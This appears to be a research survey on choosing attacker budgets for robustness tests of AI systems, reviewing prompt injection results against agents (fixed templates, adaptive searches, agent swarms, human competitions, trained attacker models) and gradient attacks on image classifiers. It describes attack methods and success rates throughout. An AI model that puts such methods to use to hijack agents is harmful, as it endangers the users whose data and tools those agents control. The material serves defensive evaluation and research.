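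Testing with a **high budget** shows whether an attack exists at all and how fast the success rate grows with more calls. A single success proves that an attack exists. A failed search can't prove that none exists, but it is stronger evidence when the search is larger and more varied. A system whose attack success rate rises from 5% at 25 calls to 6% at 500 has a different problem from one whose rate rises to 80%. When testing at a high budget is impractical, testers can extrapolate from small budgets, as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* does.

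**White-box access** shows what an attacker with full knowledge could do, including one who steals the model or works for the company that built it. It can also help find the cause of a weakness. Cornelius and colleagues noticed that SHIELD's four models had very similar weights, because they were all adapted from one earlier model. When the researchers trained the four separately, the strongest attacker's success rate fell from 64.3% to 48.9%.

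Testing at only one threat level can mislead people choosing between defences, because which defence is more accurate may depend on the level. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) compares image classifiers trained to resist changes of different sizes. Without an attack, an ordinary classifier labelled 95.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 91.1% for one trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Under a simple gradient attack with changes of up to 8/255, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 21.1% and the trained one's to 47.4%.

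Small budgets can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines models that score how well a text answers a search query. Training one of them on crude manipulations seemed to reduce attack success much more against a small search than against a larger one. Judging by the published settings, the small search could try about 8,000 variants of a text and the larger one about 131,000. Some of the apparent protection came from the small search trying too few variants to find attacks that still worked.

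### The consistency check

Testers can use dominance to check their own work. The best attack in a dominating tier must do at least as well as the best attack in the tier it dominates. If the measured success rate is lower in the dominating tier by more than chance would explain, the testers ran the stronger attacker badly.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs for image classifiers, most of which are violations of dominance. A black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, and a single-step attack shouldn't beat one that takes many steps. The success rate should rise as the attacker is allowed larger changes, and it should reach 100% when there is no limit, because the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

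One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined changed how pixel values were encoded. In its designers' white-box test, the classifier still labelled 80% of images correctly, but accuracy fell to 67% on adversarial images that the designers had prepared on a different model. An attacker with the weights could have used those same images, so the white-box figure of 80% was too high. The encoding had hidden the gradients that the white-box attack needed. Athalye and colleagues wrote an attack that got around this, and accuracy fell to 30%.

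The same check applies to the jailbreak results of Ehghaghi and colleagues. Against Qwen3-4B, an open model, the gradient attack achieved 36% of the goals, while the iterative attack, which doesn't need the weights, achieved 98%. Anyone with the weights can also run the iterative attack, so the 36% measures only the gradient attack, and the success rate for white-box access to this model is at least 98%.

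Testing with only one attack can reverse a conclusion about safety training. After the model received extra safety training, the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, while the iterative attack's fell from 98% to 75%. A tester who used only the gradient attack would conclude that the training had made the model less safe. The highest success rate among the study's three attacks fell from 98% to 83%, which suggests a modest improvement.

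Suya and colleagues adapted an attack to use the top label's score as well as the label itself, but an existing attack that used only the label mostly did better. The extra score can't have hurt, because an attacker is free to ignore it. The team concluded that research on attackers with partial scores was underdeveloped.

A tier can pass the check and still be badly tested, since the attacks in both tiers may be poor. The check also always passes when both success rates come from one run, because the share of goals achieved within 500 calls cannot be lower than the share achieved within 25. It is most useful when the two rates come from different attacks or separate runs, on the same goals and with the same judge.

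Testers can reduce the problem by running several attacks in each tier and counting a goal as achieved if any attack achieves it. Athalye and colleagues similarly recommend taking the best attack for each image instead of the attack with the best average. If one attack achieves goals 1 to 4 out of ten and another achieves goals 3 to 6, each has a success rate of 40%, but their combined rate is 60%. The attacks must share the tier's budget, so two attacks with 500 calls each make a tier of 1,000 calls. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats dividing a fixed query budget as an optimisation problem, in which the tester looks for the split that comes closest to the strongest possible combination of attacks.

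### Standards and tiers based on actors

No published standard appears to set agreed numerical boundaries between low, medium and high budgets, and the budgets used in research vary too widely to suggest any. The largest budget per goal was ten steps in the FLOP study by Ehghaghi and colleagues, 100 target calls in the Fair-ASR tests, and 100,000 queries in one of Suya and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers.

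Standards bodies are developing procedures for this kind of testing. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard meant to support the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act, has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. It bases the appropriate level of protection on the system's purpose and the context in which it operates. ISO/IEC's planned specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, will give technology-agnostic guidance on planning and carrying out red teaming.

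Another approach begins with the people who might attack. The research organisation RAND defines five "operational capacity" levels, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, take over from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights:

| Level | People | Time | Money, up to | Typical actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
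| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal group, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored group |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading experts | Years | $1 billion | Most capable states, for their top priorities |

These levels help an organisation decide which attackers to worry about. However, they were designed around the theft of weights and research secrets, and they don't specify how many queries or poisoned examples each actor could manage. The budget at each level can still be compared with the cost of an attack, which gives a partial guide. FAR.AI's estimates of $58 and $278 for finding a universal jailbreak are well within OC1's budget, while its lower bound of $14,000 for the two most resistant models exceeds OC2's.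 But a hobbyist would first have to build a toolkit like FAR.AI's.

Ranking is also a problem within OC3, because an insider has far less money and expertise than a criminal group but far more access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the two share a level because defending against them takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. This grouping makes sense for planning a security budget, but a test of OC3 would need at least two tiers.

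Evaluators of conventional products turn the grid into a single ranking by scoring attacks. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, they give an attack points on several factors and add them up. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, uses time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment.

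GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, summarises the general version of the scheme, in which time scores from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months, expertise up to 8 and secret knowledge up to 11. An amateur who works for over six months therefore scores 19 on these three factors, and a team of experts with critical inside knowledge who need less than a week scores 20. These two very different attackers score almost the same because the scheme fixes an exchange rate between time, skill and knowledge. The smartcard version uses other rates and scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out. Attacks on AI models have no accepted rates of this kind, so a single score would hide a choice of rates that readers might want to dispute.

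### Should a test limit the attacker's computation?

Athalye and colleagues argue that artificially restricting an attacker's computing power, for example to fewer than several thousand steps, is not meaningful. If one defence takes one second to break and another takes ten, they say, the second is no more robust. Their case study includes a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers reported that the classifier kept 32.8% of its accuracy under their strongest attack. They had dismissed a stronger attack, which considered many more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

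Nasr and colleagues take a similar position on language models. They give every attacker a large amount of computation because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, rather than how hard it is to break. They accept that some real security, such as encryption, depends on computational difficulty, but they distinguish between a calculation beyond current technology and one that a cluster of GPUs can finish in 24 hours.

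Ehghaghi and colleagues, who measure the attacker's work factor, hold instead that a defence succeeds if it makes attacks too expensive for realistic attackers.

Both sides appeal to classical security, where the two traditions are compatible. The work factor of a good cipher is the effort required by the best known attack, and it is too large for anyone to manage. The measured effort needed to break an AI defence is much less stable. It comes from the easiest attack that the testers happened to run, so it is only an upper bound on what a real attacker would need, and a better attack could suddenly lower it.

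The absolute amount of compute also matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues' gradient runs took about 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 goals, or roughly one to three minutes per goal. The other two attacks took 9 to 18 seconds. The ratio is large, but the difference would hardly deter an attacker with a single goal. It might deter an attacker with a million goals, who would need up to 50,000 GPU-hours for the gradient attack.

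Arbitrary limits can also distort comparisons between attacks. Researchers often allow 40 steps for attacks that optimise an image on a surrogate model. When Suya and colleagues let one such attack run for longer, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. This attack did slightly worse than another when both had 100 steps, but better when both had 30 minutes, because its steps took about half as long. They recommend running attacks until the success rate stops rising, unless the scenario imposes a time limit.

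The two positions suit different purposes. A defence that is claimed to work should be tested against an attacker with as much computation as the testers can provide, because one affordable attack refutes the claim. An operator deciding which attackers to worry about also needs to know how much effort an attack takes, since a defence that costs $14,000 to break will stop some attackers whom one costing $58 to break will not.

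Limits on target calls are easier to justify than limits on computation because the defender can enforce them. Libon and colleagues count queries and prompts against the attacker's budget, but not local computation. Athalye and colleagues also object only to unrealistic constraints, and they recognise that a threat model may specify the attacker's type of query access. But they say any compelling threat model should at least let the attacker query the system and know its design and training method. By that standard, a tier like the stranger's, with one email and no feedback, can measure exposure but can't support a claim that a defence is robust.

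### A specification for the email assistant

The table below gives low, medium and high budgets per goal for three kinds of attack on the email assistant. The goals are the same throughout, such as getting a confidential figure sent to an outside address. **All the numbers and the constraints behind them are illustrative**, except for RAND's $1,000.

| Attack type and access | Low | Medium | High |
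|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt injection:** can email the owner, sees only whether the figure arrives | 1 email | 25 emails | 500 emails |
| **Gradient-based attack:** has the weights, can send one email | Published attack, no search | 10 GPU-hours | 500 GPU-hours |
| **Data poisoning:** can add training examples, can send one email with the trigger | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |

For **prompt injection**, the assistant generates one response to each incoming email, so each email uses one target call. The low budget is one email, as from a stranger who writes once. The medium budget is 25 because the company's mail filter blocks an unfamiliar sender after 25 messages. An attacker can register more addresses, but the administrators investigate when more than 20 new senders target the same person, so the high budget is 500 emails (20 senders with 25 messages each).

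The **gradient-based** row assumes that the assistant runs on a model whose weights anyone can download. At the low level, the attacker has no suitable hardware and copies a published attack. At the medium level, the attacker uses their own graphics card for one night, or ten hours. At the high level, the attacker has 500 GPU-hours, which is what $1,000, RAND's maximum for an OC1 attacker, would buy at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The defender can't enforce this limit, so the testers should also report whether the success rate was still rising when the search stopped.

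For **data poisoning**, the provider retrains the model every month on at most ten messages from each account, so one account can contribute ten examples. The provider requires a phone number for each account, so an attacker with ten numbers can contribute 100 examples. The provider's fraud checks detect any group of more than 100 accounts, which limits the attacker to 1,000 examples.

Each budget includes everything to its left, so the consistency check applies along every row but not down the columns. "High" means only that a budget is near the top of what the constraints allow for that attack type, and 500 emails can't be ranked against 1,000 poisoned examples. To compare white-box with black-box access, the testers could add a tenth tier with the weights, 500 GPU-hours and 500 emails, which would be at least as strong as every tier in the first two rows.

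Each number is easier to dispute and update when it is derived from a constraint. If the company raised the filter's limit from 25 messages to 50, the high budget for prompt injection would become 1,000 emails. Libon and colleagues recommend basing budgets on what attackers can do instead of the size of a convenient benchmark, and repeating the evaluation when the interface changes.

They also suggest basing budgets on what legitimate users need. The company could cut the attacker's medium budget to five emails by tightening the filter, but the filter would then block any new client who wrote six times. If the company would never impose a limit on its clients, that limit is too low a budget for a persistent attacker.

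Cost also limits testing. With 50 goals, the high prompt-injection tier needs up to 25,000 responses from the assistant, and the high gradient tier needs up to 25,000 GPU-hours, or $50,000 at the assumed price. Testers who can't afford that could use fewer goals in the expensive tier, but they should compare it with the cheaper tiers on those goals alone.

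## How does prompt injection success change with the query budget?

Prompt injection succeeds more often when the attacker has more tries, but how much more depends on the target, the attacker's capability, and what the attacker learns from failed tries. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted every fixed attack from a standard benchmark, but an attacker allowed to revise the injected text up to 800 times per task succeeded on 11% of the tasks.

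### One try with a fixed attack

The simplest tests give the attacker one try with text written in advance. The most popular is AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, an agent (a model that acts by calling tools) carries out a user's request and reads data containing an instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The framework pairs 97 user tasks with attacker tasks to make 949 scenarios, and its usual attack is a fixed template.

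Leading models now resist this template. Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.0, against 26.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model. The Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) dates the saturation of such benchmarks to mid-2025, when fixed attacks stopped working on new leading models. The change was uneven, though. In tests published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues measured 0% for GPT-5 Mini but still 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once every leading model scores zero, the benchmark can't rank them or show how hard it would be to write an attack that works.

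The success rate of a single try also depends on who wrote the attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace environment. On held-out workspace tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the testers hadn't used to write them. Finding these attacks took more effort, but each use still took one try.

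### Repeating the same attack

CAISI also measured the effect of repeating an attack without changing it. Across five attacker tasks, running each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Because the attacks stayed the same, the whole increase came from randomness in the model's output.

The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script is very damaging and had a high success rate, whereas the file theft rarely succeeded but would be serious if it did. The average does not show these differences, so an owner deciding what the agent may do also needs the rate for each task.

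### Revising the attack

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. They tested eight of those defences with an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An attacker model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed eight new texts at a time, based on a selection of earlier ones. The testers ran the agent on each text, and another model scored how close the attack had come and explained why. The search was allowed up to 800 tries per scenario. Each try was a complete run of the agent, which may involve several model responses and tool calls, so it is a larger unit than a single target call.

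The table gives results for seven defences on two models. The first two defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data. The next four are separate attack detectors. The last, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still makes the same tool calls.

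| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median tries | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
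| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so all eight configurations would have had the same perfect score in a static test. The search's success rates against them ranged from 47% to 81%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON both stopped every fixed attack, but the search succeeded in 71% of scenarios against PIGuard and 89% against MELON.

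The medians cover only the scenarios where the search succeeded, so the success rate at the median try was half its final value. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, it was about 50% after 14 tries and 99% at the end. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, it was about 38% after 58 tries and 75% at the end. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, well short of the limit. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel searches would make better use of a large budget than one long search.

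Nasr and colleagues report success rates above 95% against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but not on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the rate from 75% to 47%. They believe a larger query budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, though their data neither confirm nor refute this. The rate on GPT-5 Mini was 81% with Protect AI's detector and 75% with no defence. The testers left out some scenarios for the detector, so the two rates cover different goals, and the higher one may not mean that the detector makes the model easier to attack.

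Some of the defences also made the agent less useful, which makes a low attack success rate less impressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its legitimate tasks without a defence, but 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard.

Information about the defence also raised the attacker's success rate. Against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker model had no information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker model a full description of MELON, the rate rose to 95%.

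Against the four remaining defences, the team mainly used an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. In each training round, the attacker made 160 tries per example, split into 32 separate sessions of five, and the team updated the attacker's weights based on how the tries scored. The attack succeeded in every case the team tested against StruQ, a defence that trains models to keep instructions and data apart.

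### Swarms of agents

Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker from 16 agents working in eight teams of two. Each agent can test 20 texts on the target, for a total of up to 320 tries per scenario. The agents share a ranking of the best texts so far and leave notes for one another. Each team starts with a strategy from a database that the researchers had filled by attacking an older Gemini model. The search ends when any agent finds a text that works.

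The test has 100 artificial scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record made-up blood pressure readings in a health app. The attacker's goals are mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and an attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model may refuse a harmful action even after it has mistaken the attacker's text for a legitimate instruction. Their success rates therefore measure how often a model follows the attacker's instructions, and the rates for harmful goals could be lower.

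The study reports resistance, which is the share of scenarios in which no attack succeeded, or 100% minus the attack success rate. The table compares two attackers with the same budget of 150 tries and also shows results for the stronger one with its full budget. All the targets could reason before acting, but the attackers couldn't see that reasoning.

| Target | Resistance to Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Resistance to Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Resistance to Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 tries |
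|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust target, but the attack success rate against it was still rising steeply with budget. It went from 13% at 150 tries to 34% at the full budget, so a little more than twice as many tries produced 2.6 times as many successes. These results give no reason to think that 34% is close to the maximum. For the last three models in the table, all open, the strongest attacker had already succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios by 150 tries, so a test would need a much smaller budget to show any difference between them.

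The choice of attacker mattered as much as the number of tries. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, replacing the weaker attacker with Gemini 4 Argon raised the success rate at 150 tries from 30% to 69%, and extending the budget to 320 tries raised it to 94%. Three weaker Gemini models, including 3.8 Flash, never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries in the main comparison. In a further analysis, Gemini 4 Argon's robustness was 99.1% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and between 96.7% and 100% against attackers based on the three open models. A tester with access only to these attackers could have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was almost immune. A tier's description should therefore name the attacker model as well as the budget.

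Attackers also improved when they could reuse what had worked in earlier scenarios. In one experiment, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies and with a limit of 150 tries per scenario. The target resisted 35% of the attacks when the attacker couldn't save new strategies, but only 5% when it could add each successful attack to a database and use it in later scenarios. In the second case, the attacker was also benefiting from tries made in earlier scenarios, which the limit per scenario doesn't count. An evaluator who resets the attacker after every goal will therefore underestimate someone who attacks many similar targets.

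Attackers also did better when they could see the target's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, visible reasoning lowered resistance at 150 tries from 73% to 61% when the target was the same model, and from 100% to 92% when it was Gemini 4 Argon. Resistance fell by only two percentage points for each of the two older models, which is too small a difference to mean much with 100 scenarios. The direction of the effect is consistent with Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that attackers need fewer queries when each response reveals more. Showing users a model's full reasoning may therefore have the same effect as giving attackers a larger query budget.

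Kurakin and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers and other external defences for the Gemini models in these experiments, so the figures describe the models, not Google's products. In a small additional test, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service with all its defences on. A version of their method, using GLM-5.3 as the attacker, succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. That is far below the rates in the table, but the attacker, goals and budget all differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the defences helped.

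### What a success costs

A defence can make successful attacks rarer, increase the number of queries they take, or both. Chen and colleagues measured both effects for SecPO, which trains a model to ignore injections. The model learns to respond to data containing an attack as the original model would respond to the same data without it. The training examples contain attacks that an automated search strengthened over 240 tries.

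To test the result, they reproduced Nasr and colleagues' search on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 tries each. Meta-SecAlign, in the second row, is an earlier training method that trains on weaker, fixed attacks. The tries and dollar costs in the table are averages over successful attacks only.

| Target | Median tries | Median cost | Mean tries | Mean cost | Success within 800 tries |
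|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13 | $0.43 | 26 | $0.88 | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 53 | $2.56 | 109 | $5.92 | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 96 | $13.20 | 227 | $34.90 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 | $0.91 | 70 | $2.68 | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | $1.44 | 164 | $8.64 | 11.3% |

Training with Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 26.9% to 2.2%. It made almost no difference to the success rate of an attacker allowed 800 tries, though the median success took 53 tries instead of 13. Training with SecPO slowed the attacker further and lowered the success rate at 800 tries to 8.8%. The trained model completed 91% of its legitimate AgentDojo tasks, about the same as before.

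Because they leave out failures, the cost figures can make a robust system look cheap to attack. The median success took 29 tries against both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the attacker succeeded in only 9 scenarios against GPT-5.5 and in 72 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A real attacker doesn't know in advance which goals are achievable and also pays for the searches that fail. If s searches succeed after an average of m tries, and f searches fail after using all 800, then

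tries per success = (s × m + f × 800) / s

For SecPO, this gives (7 × 227 + 73 × 800) / 7, or about 8,600 tries per success, compared with about 325 for Meta-SecAlign and 6,500 for GPT-5.5. These are rough estimates, because some failed searches may have stopped before 800 tries. By the published averages, SecPO required roughly twice as many tries as Meta-SecAlign. With the failures included, it required about 26 times as many. An attacker who gives up early on unpromising goals would need fewer tries than the estimates that include failures, so the true increase in effort is probably between twofold and 26-fold.

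The dollar figures also depend heavily on which models the attacker uses. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks, as in the original study. They also released a version that uses cheaper models and costs less than $200 for all 80 scenarios, even if every search fails. That is less than $2.50 per scenario for 800 tries, compared with $34.90 for an average of 227 tries in the original setup. Cheaper attacker models may be less effective, so the attacks at these two prices may not be equally strong.

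With only 80 scenarios, small differences in success rates are unreliable. SecPO's 8.8% represents seven successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6% to 17.2%, which includes GPT-5.5's 11.3%. The improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is much larger. Chen and colleagues cite 86% for GPT-5.2 from the published version of Nasr and colleagues' paper, which used the same kind of search. GPT-5.5 was allowed to reason in the new test and GPT-5.2 was not, which may account for part of the drop.

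They also suggest that defenders could gain an advantage if leading models refused to help write attacks. When asked, recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were willing. This matters for setting realistic tiers because, in the swarm results, the attacker that succeeded in a third of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon was Gemini 4 Argon itself, with Google's safety classifiers turned off. An outside attacker may be limited to the willing open models, which have yet to catch up.

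### Human attackers

The largest public test with human attackers was a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Participants could see the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger, so they had more information than most real attackers. In almost all scenarios, they also had to hide the attack, so an attempt failed if the agent performed the harmful action but its final message hinted at the attack.

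The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeded was much higher, at 13 of 37 (35%) for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 320 per goal, so the 35% is loosely comparable to an ASR@320, although participants spread their attempts unevenly and could learn from one another.

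The concealment rule substantially lowered these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final message hid the attack in only about half of those. The same breakdown implies that Claude Opus 4.5 performed the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the official rate. The higher figures are more relevant to an operator who cares mainly about the action.

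Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This differs from a budget curve because participants could succeed against the same goal many times, so the total can keep growing after the share of goals achieved has levelled off. The steady growth does show that attackers kept finding or reusing working attacks throughout the competition.

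The rates also varied by type of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. The order was different for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools. A single figure for the model would not show which use is riskier.

After the competition, the researchers tried a sample of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed set of attacks is therefore a much harder test if its attacks have already beaten robust models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends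 such competitions particularly for testing models that already resist known attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which people attacked the same 29 scenarios as an automated search. In each scenario at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios with 800 tries. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

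In an open competition, the success rate per attempt depends on who takes part as well as on the defence. In one of Nasr and colleagues' challenges, participants succeeded in 9.3% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is a detector that only blocks suspicious text, so it shouldn't make an agent easier to attack. The people who tried the defended version were probably more skilled or already had attacks that worked.

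### Attackers trained on many targets

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. The attacker was rewarded when a valid attack worked, and the defenders when they resisted and still finished their task. The attacker could change only one piece of outside content, such as an email or a search result, but it could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models.

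Wallace and colleagues also measured how much seeing the target's earlier responses helps the attacker. They used an ordinary model as the attacker and gave it the same number of tries in two conditions, one where it wrote each attack independently and one where it saw how the target had responded before writing the next. The success rate rose with the number of tries in both conditions, but it rose further when the attacker could see the responses, and the gap widened as the budget grew.

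Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people by reusing scenarios from the Gray Swan competition and replacing the participants' attacks with new ones, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did best. The researchers caution that people may still think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

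GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office that another AI system managed. It tried many messages in a simulation before sending the real machine one that cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Counting only messages to the real machine would leave out nearly all of this search.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the attack success rate against that model varies greatly with the test. When OpenAI replayed human attacks from the Gray Swan competition, none succeeded. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario and could test them on the model, the average success rate was below 4%. On sets of GPT-Red's strongest attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, the success rate ranged from 11% to just under 50%.

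The 4% figure is an average across attempts, so the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded could be higher, and the figure isn't comparable with the 34% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker that then tested it. The tests on unfamiliar scenarios show that the model learned more than a list of known attacks, but an attacker with a different style might still do better than GPT-Red. However, the test left out the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products, which would make a real attack harder.

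### Figures from developers

Developers' published rates are hard to compare because they apply to different tiers. Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's safety report for Gemini 4, which lists success rates below 1% against recent Gemini models for attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition. Those attacks are static and were written for other models. The same researchers measured a 34% success rate against Gemini 4 Argon for an adaptive attacker with 320 tries and harmless goals. Both figures can be correct, but a buyer who saw only the first would learn little about how the model holds up against a persistent attacker.

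Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, is an older example of why publishing success rates for several budgets is useful. Without safeguards, attacks on an agent that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

A rate of zero needs the same information about the attacker. A commissioned test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found a success rate of 0.00% over 72 scenarios run ten times each. The security researcher Johann Rehberger later reported success rates of 60 to 80% on a small sample. The two results are compatible because running a scenario ten times shows how consistently the tested attacks fail, within a margin of error, but not whether other attacks would. Rehberger's sample is too small to give a precise rate, but a single working attack is enough to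 show that the zero didn't apply to every attacker.

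## What do gradient-based attacks add to query-based tests?

Gradient-based attacks let testers look for weaknesses that an attacker might take a very long time to find by trial and error. Most of the prompt injection attackers in the previous section had to learn from the target's responses, whereas someone with the model's weights can calculate which changes to the input should help. This works very well on images, but on text it has often worked less well than asking another language model to rewrite the attack.

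### Searching around an image

To a model, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, each from 0 to 255. If the perturbation size ε is 16/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 16, so a value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. (The fraction appears because researchers rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1.) For an original image x, the attacker can choose any image in the set

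{x + δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th number. Projected gradient descent searches this set by repeating one step:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε)

Here g is the gradient of the loss for the correct label and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction each number should move, and clip cuts any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

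One gradient calculation shows which way to change each of the 150,528 input values. Attackers without the weights have to estimate those directions, which is why even the best-informed attackers in Ilyas and colleagues' study needed a median of 11,550 queries.

Besides ε, the attacker has budgets for steps and restarts. If α is 1/255 and ε is 16/255, a search that starts from the original image needs 16 steps to reach the edge of the permitted set, so a ten-step test would never try the largest changes. A search can also get stuck where no small step helps. The attacker can then restart from another random point in the set, and the attack counts as a success if any restart works. Five restarts of 40 steps take as many gradient calculations as one run of 200 steps, but they search differently, so a test report should give both the number of restarts and the steps in each. Athalye and colleagues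 used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many the search needed to converge.

### Larger changes and longer searches

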